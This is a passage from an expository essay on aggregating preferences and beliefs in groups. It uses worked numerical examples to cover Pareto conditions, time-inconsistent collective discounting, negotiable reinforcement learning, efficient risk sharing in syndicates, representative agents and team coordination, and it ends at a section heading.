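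Suppose Ann finds a 50% chance of rain most plausible, Bob finds 51% most plausible, and each finds the other's figure only slightly less plausible. Their views are almost the same, but the group still has to ignore one of them. This suggests that the difficulty comes from applying the Pareto condition to every unanimous preference, since making the members' or the group's probabilities less precise doesn't remove it.

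### Members who reserve judgment

An agent with a set of probabilities often has no opinion about which of two acts is better. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) apply Pareto\* to groups of such agents. Pareto\* forbids a group from holding a ranking that none of its members holds. In this setting, it leads to spurious unanimity even when all the members have the same beliefs.

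In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform whose outcome depends on which of two states occurs.

| Utility of the reform | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 |
| Total | −40 | −40 |

Ann and Bob both think the probability of state A is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she doesn't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. Bob doesn't either, because he expects 10 at 0.2. By Pareto\*, the group must not rank the status quo at least as high either. But Ann and Bob's total from the reform is −40 in both states, so a group that weights the two equally prefers the status quo whatever it believes.

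Kurata and Nakamura prove that this happens quite generally when members' tastes are varied enough. A group that satisfies Pareto\* can give positive weight to more than one member's tastes only if those members share a single exact probability distribution. Otherwise, one member's tastes alone determine the group's utility function. Sharing a set of distributions isn't enough, because Ann and Bob can each use a different part of it to support the same conclusion.

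We can fix this by applying Pareto\* only where the members have the same tastes about the outcomes involved. The group's utility function can then be a weighted sum that includes every member's utility function. The group's beliefs must also meet a new requirement. If we pick one probability distribution from each member's set, the group's set must contain some weighted average of those distributions.

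For instance, suppose the reform is worth 30 to both politicians in state A and −70 to both in state B, so they should want it only if the probability of state A is at least 0.7. Ann's probabilities for state A run from 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob's run from 0.2 to 0.3. Ann could pick 0.6 and Bob 0.3, both of which make the reform worse than the status quo. Danan and his co-authors had proposed a similar restriction of the ordinary Pareto condition to shared tastes, which would let the group settle on 0.8 and adopt the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's condition would not, because it requires the group's set of probabilities to include one between 0.3 and 0.6.

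In this case a single probability, such as 0.45, would be enough, and the group could have complete preferences. But if Ann and Bob each have the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, they could both pick 0.2 or both pick 0.8, so the group's set must contain both probabilities. The group then has a utility function that counts both members' tastes but no single probability distribution to use with it, so it has to leave some acts unranked.

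## Does a group's utility function stay the same over time?

Harsanyi's theorem gives a group fixed weights on its members' utilities, which is enough for a group that decides once. But families and firms decide repeatedly, and the weights everyone accepts at the start may have to change because some members are more patient than others or because members disagree about what will happen.

### Patience

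Suppose Ann and Bob share every benefit their group receives. For each period they have to wait for a benefit, Ann multiplies its utility by 0.9 and Bob multiplies it by 0.5. These numbers are their discount factors. The group counts Ann and Bob equally, so it averages their discounted utilities.

| Value of one unit of utility received in | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
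| Bob | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Group | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The group prefers 10 units now, which it values at 10, to 14 units next period, which it values at 9.8. But it values 14 units in period 2 at 7.42 and 10 units in period 1 at only 7.0, so it plans to wait for the 14. When period 1 arrives, the 10 is available immediately and the 14 is one period away. If the group still weights its members equally, it abandons its plan and takes the 10.

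Neither member has changed their mind, since Ann always wanted to wait and Bob never did. Valued from period 0, Ann gains 2.34 from waiting and Bob loses 1.5, but valued from period 1, she gains 2.6 and he loses 3. Being one period closer doubles his loss but increases her gain by only a ninth.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this happens whenever members have the same utility function and the group gives fixed positive weights to at least two with different discount factors. Such a group is present-biased: it is less patient about delaying immediate benefits than distant ones. Bob discounts the future more heavily than Ann, so her preferences have more influence on how the group values later periods. The group's discount factor is 0.70 for the first period of delay, about 0.76 for the second and 0.81 for the third, and it approaches Ann's 0.9.

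### One discount factor for everyone

The group could avoid the reversal by using a single discount factor, such as 0.7, but then it would sometimes overrule both members. Suppose a change would add 48 units in period 0, remove 140 in period 1 and add 100 in period 2.

- Ann: 48 − 126 + 81 = 3
- Bob: 48 − 70 + 25 = 3
- Group: 48 − 98 + 49 = −1

Both members want the change, but the group rejects it. Jackson and Yariv show how to build such an example for any group discount factor strictly between the members' own. If the group is more patient or less patient than every member, it is even easier to find a case where it overrules them all.

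The main theorem of *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) is about a group whose members receive a common stream of benefits. Each member has a constant discount factor and a smooth, increasing utility function. If the group's utility function is also smooth, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies the paper's definition of time consistency, the group must use one member's discount factor. That member is a dictator, unless others with different tastes have the same discount factor. The theorem needs more than two periods, because with only two the group can use the average discount factor. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because it produces cycles like the three travellers' unless a majority of the members share a discount factor.

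*The aggregation of preferences* (Zuber, 2011) covers the case where each person has their own stream of benefits. If a group respects the Pareto condition, ignores the past and is time consistent, its members' utilities must be additive and its own utility must be a linear combination of theirs. If its preferences are also stationary, meaning that delaying two options by the same amount never changes their ranking, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

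Jackson and Yariv compare periods to states of the world, and discount factors to probabilities. Their theorem therefore resembles the impossibility result about combining members' different beliefs, although the proofs differ and neither result implies the other.

### Letting the weights move

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines requirements that we should keep separate.

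| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Time consistency | If the group prefers one plan today, and both plans start the same way, it still prefers that plan tomorrow. |
| Time invariance | The group ranks possible futures the same way in every period, whatever has happened. |
| Stationarity | Today's ranking of two options stays the same if we delay both by one period. |

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. Ann and Bob's group can't be stationary unless it ignores one of them, so it can't be both time consistent and time invariant. With fixed equal weights, it is time invariant but not time consistent, so it breaks its plans.

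Millner and Heal prove that a group that maximises a weighted sum is time consistent if and only if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can rescale them to add up to 1. In period 1, the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is 0.9 to 0.5, which gives weights of about 0.64 and 0.36. The group then values 14 units next period at

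14 × (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5) ≈ 10.6,

which is more than 10, so it waits as planned.

By period 10, Ann's weight is more than 350 times Bob's. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the original plan already favoured her that much in period 10. In period 0, Bob valued benefits in period 10 at about a thousandth of their full value, so he had very little reason to care what the group planned for then.

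Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, defend letting the weights change over time with a story about identical twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who share an inheritance equally. Suppose each gets $100,000, and every year Ada spends half of what she has left while Bertha spends a tenth. After ten years Ada has about $98 and Bertha has nearly $35,000. A planner who ignores the past and still weights the twins equally would give half of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair. Miyagishima (2023) similarly argues that ignoring history can be desirable for an individual's decisions without being desirable for a society's.

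This defence is weaker for Ann and Bob. Ada has less left because she has already enjoyed her money, but Bob has only had more influence over the early periods, and he has received exactly the same benefits as Ann. If he still cares about period 10 when it comes, we can't tell him that he has already had his share.

Millner and Heal think time invariance is a more realistic description of successive generations. If a country finds a large oil field, the citizens alive then decide how much to extract, and later citizens decide again by weighing their own opinions. Millner and Heal don't claim that a country ought to decide this way.

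### What groups do

Jackson and Yariv also ran experiments in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. About three quarters of these planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. No time passed in the experiments, so tokens of different colours stood for the periods, and the experimenters set discount factors by paying each person less for the later colours. For example, a planner might choose between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second, and then between 105 in the second and 160 in the third.

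Millner and Heal point out that this tests stationarity. To test time consistency, the experimenters would have had to let a period pass and then ask the planners whether they still wanted the rest of their plan. Millner and Heal also cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, who strongly rejected a model with fixed weights and a common discount factor but found considerable support for one in which the weights change as time consistency requires.

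### Combining objectives in one agent

The same problem can arise inside a single agent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes a procrastinator who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total value today |
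|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The procrastinator plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day the table looks the same, so he plays again, and he ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis studies reinforcement learning, in which an artificial agent learns to maximise numerical rewards. These rewards are usually Markovian, meaning they depend only on the agent's present situation and action. He proves that an agent can't always combine objectives with different discount factors into a Markovian reward if the agent satisfies the VNM axioms, Pareto indifference and time consistency, and gives every objective some influence.

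The reason is short. Let objective i have weight wᵢ and discount factor γᵢ, and let the agent's own discount factor be γ. Judged by the objectives, what happens from tomorrow onwards counts today with weight wᵢγᵢ. Judged by the agent, it counts with weight γwᵢ, because the agent will use the same weights tomorrow and discounts the total by γ. Consistency requires

wᵢγᵢ = γwᵢ

for every objective, so all the discount factors must be equal. If the weights can change to wᵢ′ tomorrow, the condition becomes wᵢγᵢ = γwᵢ′, and the agent can satisfy it by making the new weights proportional to wᵢγᵢ. This is Millner and Heal's rule again.

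After one day of play, the procrastinator's weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing one more day and then working is worth 2.68, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so he works. His reward for playing depends on whether he has played before, but he can track this with one extra number for each objective instead of remembering every day.

Pitis doubts that anyone should follow such a plan forever, because it lets the preferences of the first period control all the later ones. He suggests mixing some fresh weights into the inherited ones each period. In one of his examples, the procrastinator gradually comes to want a day of play now and then. With 98% inherited and 2% fresh weight, he plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. By his first-day preferences, this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for never playing again. The loss is small because his first-day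 self cares little about the distant future.

### Being right about the rain

Weights can also change when people disagree about facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people who build a machine to act for both of them. Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights, but she thinks there is a 90% chance of rain and he thinks there is a 30% chance. They want an efficient plan, meaning one that can't be made better for either of them without making it worse for the other. As with the two friends who let the weather decide their holiday, such a plan gives more influence to whoever predicted the weather better, so Ann gains influence if it rains and Bob gains influence if it doesn't.

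If it rains, the machine should weight Ann and Bob in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.3, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 when scaled to sum to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.35, and the weights are 0.125 and 0.875. Every later observation likewise multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to that observation. If Ann and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and the machine would maximise Harsanyi's fixed sum.

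In Critch's example, a machine allocates a cake between Ann and Bob. Getting the whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and sharing it is worth 20 to each. Ann is 90% sure that the machine's camera will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show green. If the machine gives Ann the whole cake when the camera shows red and Bob the whole cake when it shows green, each expects 27. A machine that gives their utilities fixed weights can't match this for both of them. With equal weights, it always divides the cake, and each gets 20.

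The plan is a bet, and like the duel it appeals to both people only because they disagree. It produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while sharing produces 40. Critch assumes that Ann and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which excludes cases like the two doctors who hadn't combined their tests. Pitis adds that when the machine knows more than the people it serves, settling their bets gives a socially worse result, and that it would be better to bring their beliefs into agreement.

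Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested this in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* with a simulated agent on a frozen lake. The first person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and was certain that it would never slip. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and thought it had a 20% chance of slipping on each move. When the lake wasn't slippery, the agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Those moves had multiplied the second person's weight by 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and left the first person's unchanged. When the lake was slippery, the agent slipped on its first move. The first person had given this a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

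### Is there still one utility function?

When only patience differs, the answer is yes. Millner and Heal show that the moving weights are equivalent to constant weights on lifetime utility, counted from period 0. For Ann and Bob, the group's utility for a whole history of benefits c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on is

U = ½ Σ 0.9ᵗ u_A(cₜ) + ½ Σ 0.5ᵗ u_B(cₜ).

This function never changes. The weights appear to move only if we leave out the past and start counting time again from the present. The group has to remember when it started, but a single person with a constant discount factor doesn't. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a survey, instead represents the decision maker by a sequence of utility functions. The functions in that sequence all support the same plan if the weights move, but not if they are fixed.

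When beliefs differ, we can still write a single utility function over whole histories, but we have to choose the group's probabilities ourselves. If we give rain a probability of 0.6, Ann's and Bob's weights are 0.75 and 0.25 after rain, and 0.125 and 0.875 after a dry day. If we choose 0.5 instead, the weights become 0.9 and 0.3 after rain, and 0.1 and 0.7 after a dry day. Both versions rank every plan the same way, so we can't infer what the group believes about rain from its choices. Mongin found this difficulty with groups whose utilities vary with the state.

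### Would the members renegotiate?

If the weights move as these rules require, and both remain positive, Ann and Bob will never find a change that they both prefer. At each stage, the rest of the plan still maximises a positively weighted sum of their current expected utilities, so any change that helped one would hurt the other. But *Discounting Under Disagreement* finds that a planner's consumption plans can be renegotiation-proof even when they are time inconsistent, so this advantage is not unique to moving weights.

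Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a member who has lost influence may still be tempted to end the cooperation. On the frozen lake, they estimated how much reward the losing person expected at each step. That person remained hopeful until the agent turned towards goal 1, and then their expectations fell sharply.

If Bob can demand equal weights again whenever he loses a bet, Ann has no reason to give him the chance to win one. She would insist on equal weights from the start, and they would share the cake and get 20 each, although each expected 27 from the bet.

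## When does a group that shares a risky payoff act as one agent?

Most of the groups so far had to choose among outcomes they could not divide, such as a holiday or a child's treat. A group that invests money also has to decide how to divide the payoff, and this decision sometimes lets it act as one agent. In *The theory of syndicates* (1968), the economist Robert Wilson studied groups whose members make a common decision under uncertainty and then share the payoff, which he called syndicates. He asked when we can construct one utility function and one set of probabilities for a syndicate.

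The answer matters in practice. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, imagine three oil companies that could buy a lease together. If the lease is worth buying however they divide the costs and revenues, they can buy it now and argue about the division later. Otherwise they have to settle the division first and may lose the lease in the meantime.

### Dividing a risk efficiently

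Suppose Ann and Bob dislike risk, agree about probabilities and care only about their own money. A sharing rule sets how much each of them gets for every possible payoff. It is efficient if no change would help one without hurting the other.

Marginal utility, written u′, is the extra utility a person gets from one more dollar. Suppose a coin toss decides the payoff, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to Ann after heads as after tails, while to Bob it is worth the same either way. Bob can then promise Ann a dollar after heads in return for $1.50 after tails, and both gain. A trade of this kind is possible whenever the ratio of Ann's marginal utility to Bob's differs between two states. An efficient rule therefore keeps the ratio constant, so for some positive weights w₁ and w₂,

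w₁u₁′(x₁) = w₂u₂′(x₂)

in every state, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts Ann and Bob receive. This is also the rule that makes w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) as large as possible for each total payoff x. If U(x) is that largest value, the pair can rank risks by the expected value of U.

So if the members agree about probabilities and have fixed their weights, the group always has a VNM utility function. But the members have to bargain over the weights, and a different pair of weights may produce a different U. It is harder to determine when the group would make the same choices whatever the weights.

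### Two members with constant risk tolerance

A person's risk tolerance is

t = −u′/u″,

where u″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes. If Ann's tolerance is $10,000, an extra $100 lowers her marginal utility by about 1%. People with a higher tolerance accept more risk. If the tolerance is the same at every level of wealth, the utility function is exponential, u(x) = −e^(−x/t), up to a positive affine transformation.

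The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed sum that a person finds exactly as good. For exponential utility it is

−t × ln(expected value of e^(−x/t)).

Let Ann's tolerance be 10,000 and Bob's 30,000, and offer them an even chance of gaining 20,000 or losing 12,000. The certainty equivalents for each of them alone are

Ann: −10,000 × ln(½e^(−2) + ½e^(1.2)) = −10,000 × ln 1.728 ≈ −5,500
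Bob: −30,000 × ln(½e^(−0.667) + ½e^(0.4)) = −30,000 × ln 1.0026 ≈ −80.

Although the gamble gains 4,000 on average, neither Ann nor Bob would take it alone. Splitting it equally hardly helps, because half the gamble is worth about −910 to Ann and 950 to Bob. Bob would have to give Ann nearly all of his gain for her to accept.

To find the efficient division, we put the exponential functions into the condition on marginal utilities and take logarithms. The result is that x₁/10,000 − x₂/30,000 is constant. Since x₁ + x₂ = x,

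x₁ = ¼x + c and x₂ = ¾x − c,

where c is a fixed payment from Bob to Ann. The weights affect only c. If c is zero, Ann gains 5,000 or loses 3,000, and Bob gains 15,000 or loses 9,000:

Ann: −10,000 × ln(½e^(−0.5) + ½e^(0.3)) ≈ 220
Bob: −30,000 × ln(½e^(−0.5) + ½e^(0.3)) ≈ 660.

Both now want the gamble. The total, 880, is what the whole gamble would be worth to one person with a tolerance of 40,000:

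−40,000 × ln(½e^(−0.5) + ½e^(0.3)) = −40,000 × ln 0.978 ≈ 880.

Changing c moves value from one member to the other, dollar for dollar, and leaves the total at 880. Before agreeing on c, the pair can therefore rank every risk as this one person would.

They could also let either member choose for both. Ann bears a quarter of every risk, so she ranks the group's gambles as someone with four times her tolerance would if they bore all the risk. Bob bears three quarters and ranks them the same way. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (2022) extends this result to the wider class of groups described below. Larger groups can bear more risk because their members' tolerances add up. A hundred people with Ann's tolerance would value the gamble at about 3,870, close to its average gain.

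### The general condition

The group's ranking of risks does not depend on the division if every member's risk tolerance is linear in wealth, with the same slope:

tᵢ(m) = aᵢ + bm,

where m is the member's own wealth. The number aᵢ can differ between members, but b cannot. If b is 0, utility is exponential. If b is 1, it is logarithmic, and other positive values give power functions.

*Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules* (Hara, Huang and Kuzmics, 2007) restates a result of Wilson's that explains why. Under efficient sharing, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of the members' tolerances, and each member's share of the next dollar equals their share of that sum. If every member's tolerance has the same slope b, moving a dollar from Ann to Bob lowers her tolerance by b and raises his by b, so the total depends only on how much money the group has.

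The sharing rule is then linear, so each member receives a fixed payment plus a constant fraction of the payoff. For exponential utility, the weights determine only the fixed payments. If Ann and Bob both have logarithmic utility in their own wealth, the weights determine the fractions instead. The pair's risk tolerance equals their total wealth whether Ann owns half of it or nine tenths.

### Members with different slopes

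Suppose Ann's tolerance stays at 10,000 but Bob has logarithmic utility, so his tolerance equals his wealth. If he has 80,000, the pair's tolerance is 90,000, and he would take the earlier gamble by himself. If he has 10,000, the pair's tolerance is only 20,000. The best division that leaves Ann no worse off is as bad for Bob as losing about 2,300 for certain, so they refuse. Moving money between them would therefore change which risks they accept, even if their combined wealth stayed the same.

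The efficient division also stops being linear in the group's wealth. Bob takes half of the next dollar when he has 10,000 and eight ninths of it when he has 80,000. Hara and colleagues prove that when members' tolerances are linear with different slopes, the group's tolerance curves upwards as its wealth grows. The group's utility function may then belong to a different class from any of its members'. Members whose slopes are above the group's take a growing fraction of each extra dollar.

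Equal slopes seem unlikely in a large population. Hara and colleagues cite estimates of relative risk aversion, which is wealth divided by risk tolerance. The median is around 7, but 5% of people are at 33 or higher and 5% are at 1.3 or lower. If each person's relative risk aversion stays constant as their wealth changes, their slope is 1 divided by it, so the slopes at 33 and 1.3 differ by a factor of about 25.

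A group could still use linear sharing to keep its contract simple. Jensen, in *How Suboptimal Are Linear Sharing Rules*, finds that this can leave two investors in a common pool much worse off if they have different attitudes to risk, partly because the pool's portfolio suits neither of them.

### A toss between two rejected options

Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that a group departs from the status quo only if everyone consents. They find that unless all members have linear risk tolerances with the same slope, from almost any starting point there are two risks that the group would refuse separately, although it would accept a lottery between them.

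A couple may agree to toss a coin between two holidays even though they would refuse either one if it were certain. Suppose one spouse wants to play tennis in the Bahamas, the other wants to shop in Paris, and each would rather stay at home than go on the other's trip. A group that shares money can divide it, so it is less obvious why a coin toss would help.

Take Ann with her constant tolerance of 10,000, and Bob with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 10,000. Someone offers them an even chance of gaining 50,000 or losing 14,000. If Ann is to be no worse off, the best they can do for Bob is equivalent to a certain loss of about 530, so they refuse. But they can both gain from a coin toss that gives them this gamble on heads and nothing on tails, if they divide the results like this:

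| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, no gamble | +1,500 | −1,500 |
| Heads, and the gamble wins | +17,500 | +32,500 |
| Heads, and the gamble loses | −7,400 | −6,600 |

The arrangement is worth about 20 to Ann and 110 to Bob. He pays her if there is no gamble, and in return she accepts worse terms if there is one. A dollar matters much more to Bob when he might be down to his last few thousand, so he gains more from this exchange than he gives up. They would still agree if tails cost Bob another 50. They would then be accepting the coin flip even though they would refuse the result of either side if it were offered on its own.

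This violates independence, as Diamond's coin toss did. His group wanted the toss because it was fair, whereas Ann and Bob want this one only because each expects to do better. If they had fixed their weights in advance, they would satisfy independence. But the weights that produce this division would require Bob to pay Ann about 1,500 even without a gamble, and he has no reason to accept that.

Some properties of individuals carry over to these groups. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that a group of risk-averse members is also risk-averse, and that if the members become less risk-averse as they get richer, so does the group.

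### Members who also bet

When members disagree about probabilities, efficient sharing includes bets between them. If Ann and Bob, the exponential pair, put the chance of rain at 90% and 30% respectively, they still divide the group's payoff one quarter to three quarters. Apart from any fixed payment, Bob also pays Ann about 8,200 if it rains, and she pays him about 14,600 if it doesn't. They make the same bet whichever investment they choose.

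The pair still chooses as one agent with a tolerance of 40,000. According to Pratt and Zeckhauser's formula, its probabilities are a geometric average of the members', weighted by their shares of the total tolerance. Rain and dry weather are therefore in the ratio

0.9^¼ × 0.3^¾ to 0.1^¼ × 0.7^¾, or about 0.395 to 0.430,

which makes the probability of rain 48%. Dietrich's rule for combining beliefs was also a geometric average, but here the weights have nothing to do with evidence. Bob has more influence on the group's forecast because he is more willing to bear risk, even if Ann is the meteorologist.

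Mongin's result about dictators does not apply to the syndicate's utility function, because that function ranks only total payoffs. The result would apply to a ranking of plans that also specify who gets what in each state.

With logarithmic utility, the group's probabilities depend on the members' weights. If Ann and Bob have equal weight, their probability of rain is the ordinary average, 60%. If Ann has three quarters of the weight, it is 75%. They may therefore be unable to decide whether to invest in umbrellas until they have agreed how to divide the payoff. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that, when beliefs differ, the group's choices don't depend on the weights only if every member has constant risk tolerance.

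If members differ in the slopes of their risk tolerance as well as in their beliefs, even fixed weights may not give the group a single utility function that serves in every state. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, give an example in which one member has logarithmic utility and the other's utility is the square root of wealth. The first member's tolerance equals their wealth and the second's is twice their wealth, so the group's tolerance depends on how wealth is divided between them, which depends on who wins the bet.

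Wilson concluded that, when beliefs differ, a group with fixed weights acts as one agent if and only if each member's share is a straight-line function of the payoff in every state. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that straight-line shares are sufficient but not necessary.

Their counterexample, adapted here to the weather, has three members. Ann and Bob both have logarithmic utility and equal weights, so together they act as one person who gives rain a probability of 60%. Carol has square-root utility and also thinks the probability is 60%. Because she agrees with the pair, all three act as one agent, even though their efficient sharing rule is curved. But Bob and Carol could not act as one agent without Ann, because they differ in both their beliefs and their slopes.

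The order in which a syndicate recruits its members can therefore matter. Ann and Bob could tell Carol all she needed to know about them with one utility function and one probability. If Bob and Carol tried to recruit Ann, they would have to explain their separate preferences and beliefs. Amershi and Stoeckenius show that straight-line sharing is necessary if a syndicate must be able to split into smaller syndicates in every possible way, or if it must act as one agent whatever its members believe.

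### Why the case is narrow

Even the result for the exponential pair depends on assumptions that many groups don't meet. The payoff has to be divisible. The traveller and her friend can't send a quarter of the holiday to Amsterdam and three quarters to Cardiff, so efficient sharing doesn't help them unless one can pay the other enough to make up for a bad destination.

This result also assumes that members care only about their own shares. Eliashberg and Winkler (1981), in *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making*, drop this assumption and give each member a utility function over the whole division, so that Bob can object to receiving three times as much as Ann. Once the group has chosen a weight for each member's function, it picks the division that maximises the weighted sum, and it still has a utility function for total payoffs. In the simplest version, the group's risk tolerance is still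 a sum, but it adds the group's tolerances for risks to Ann's payoff and to Bob's, rather than Ann's and Bob's own tolerances. Both can depend on the weights, because each combines Ann's and Bob's preferences about that person's payoff.

The contract must also be enforceable. If the earlier gamble loses, Ann owes 3,000 that she would rather keep. If Bob expects her to refuse to pay, he faces an even chance of gaining 15,000 or losing 12,000. That gamble is worth about −1,440 to him, so he turns it down. Everyone must also be able to observe the event they bet on. If a member can influence the payoff by working harder, sharing the risk may weaken the incentive to do so. Pratt and Zeckhauser exclude this case by assumption.

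Most people also face risks outside the group, such as losing a job. Members with exponential utility can ignore those risks when they judge an unrelated gamble. For the other utility functions with linear risk tolerance, an uncertain income generally makes the tolerance nonlinear, so the members' preferences can no longer be combined in the same simple way.

### The representative consumer

Economists often go further and model all the households in a country as one consumer who maximises utility. The theory of syndicates may justify this. If markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every state of the world, they end up sharing risks efficiently. Hara and colleagues explain that, if people also agree about probabilities, the function U for the appropriate weights is the utility function of a representative consumer. But the weights depend on who owns what, so a change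 in the distribution of wealth can change this utility function.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this makes the representative individual unreliable for judging policies. He cites a model of rules on how much investors may borrow to buy shares. The rules constrain only some investors, so a representative who matched the whole market beforehand no longer matches it afterwards, and a forecast based on that representative would be wrong.

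A representative consumer may also fail to be a VNM agent. In *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues (1986) consider people who have fixed shares of total income and constant relative risk aversion that differs from person to person. Some utility function describes their total purchases exactly, but it isn't an expected utility. A VNM agent whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs approximates those purchases well when risks are small, and would match them exactly if everyone had exponential utility instead.

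Kirman's most serious objection is that we can't use a representative agent's preferences to decide which situation is better for the people it represents. In an example from Michael Jerison, the representative's choices match what two people buy in total, and it prefers situation a to situation b, yet both people prefer b. Kirman concludes that economists should abandon the representative agent.

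This reversal can't happen with Ann and Bob's U as long as they keep the same weights, because U is a weighted sum of their utilities and is higher whenever both are better off. Jerison's representative only has to match the total purchases of two people with fixed shares of income, and nobody has chosen those shares to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

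## How can separate agents come to act on one utility function?

A group can also try to acquire a utility function, but its members may fail to act on it even if they all want exactly the same thing.

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory. In a 1972 book quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), they defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". The members also have the same beliefs, according to Radner (2018), but they make different decisions and may have different information. Team theory covers who should make each decision, what each member should know, and which rule each member should follow.

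Suppose two scouts are looking for water, and the only well is equally likely to be east or west. They can't confer, and they both follow the same rule. If the rule is to go east, they find the well half the time. If each scout tosses a coin to choose a direction, at least one of them finds it three quarters of the time. The group has an ordinary VNM utility function, 1 for water and 0 for none, but each scout should strictly prefer tossing a coin to going either way, which no single expected-utility maximiser would do. *Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually*, an online post, makes this point generally, for members who act separately on a common rule. If the scouts had agreed that the taller one goes east and the other west, they would have been certain to find the well.

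### Lunch at the wrong restaurant

Ann and Bob have arranged to meet for lunch, but they forgot to settle where and can't reach each other.

| Utility to each of them | Bob goes to A | Bob goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to A | 2 | 0 |
| Ann goes to B | 0 | 1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. Both going to A is an equilibrium, but so is both going to B, because if Bob is at B, Ann gets 1 by joining him and 0 by going to A. In a third equilibrium, each goes to A with probability 1/3 and gets only 2/3 on average.

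Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, note that when members share one objective, whatever is best for the team is always a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium may not be best for the team. In some teams, every Nash equilibrium is best. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates Radner's theorem that, for teams with smooth, convex costs and under some technical conditions, the team's rules are the best possible if no small change to any one member's rule would help.

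Agents who want the same outcome can get stuck at a worse one when their payoff isn't smooth. Suppose Ann and Bob are rowing, each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and their speed is the lower of the two efforts. If both row at 0.3, neither can speed up the boat alone, although both would like to row at 1. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) gives a general warning about payoffs with kinks like this one. If a small mismatch reduced their speed only a little, one of them could row slightly harder and the other could follow. Ann and Bob can't take small steps like these toward restaurant A.

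In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) point out that even if Ann and Bob are rational and know that about each other, we can't derive that they should both go to A, obvious as that seems. Ann should go to A if she thinks the chance that Bob will go there is above 1/3. Bob's choice depends in the same way on what he expects of her, so their rationality alone doesn't settle what either should expect.

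### Talk and convention

If Ann can phone Bob, she can tell him that she is going to A. Economists call this cheap talk, because it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such talk can be useful but doesn't always lead to the best equilibrium. Here Ann has no reason to lie, so Bob can believe her. But there is also an equilibrium in which Ann talks at random and Bob ignores whatever she says. Farrell and Rabin call this absurd for people who share a language, though it is consistent with rationality.

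*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes a disagreement about when talk is enough for agents to coordinate. Farrell thought Bob should believe Ann's statement of her plans if she would want to carry them out once he believed her. Robert Aumann thought she must also want him to believe it only if it is true. Both conditions hold in the lunch example. Suppose instead that someone who eats alone at B gets 1.5, because the place is quieter. Ann and Bob's aims are then no longer identical, because Ann wants Bob to go to A even if she is going to B. She would tell him she was going to A whatever she planned, so Aumann's condition fails.

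Agents can coordinate by following a convention instead of talking to each other. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises the core of the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, which is that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems. They need not begin with an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes David Hume's example of two men who row a boat in time without promising each other anything. It also quotes Bertrand Russell's doubt that elders who had never spoken could have met and agreed what to call a cow.

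If Ann and Bob have always met at B, however, each has a good reason to go there again. A convention helps each predict what the other will do, but it can keep them at an outcome they both like less than another available one.

### Team reasoning

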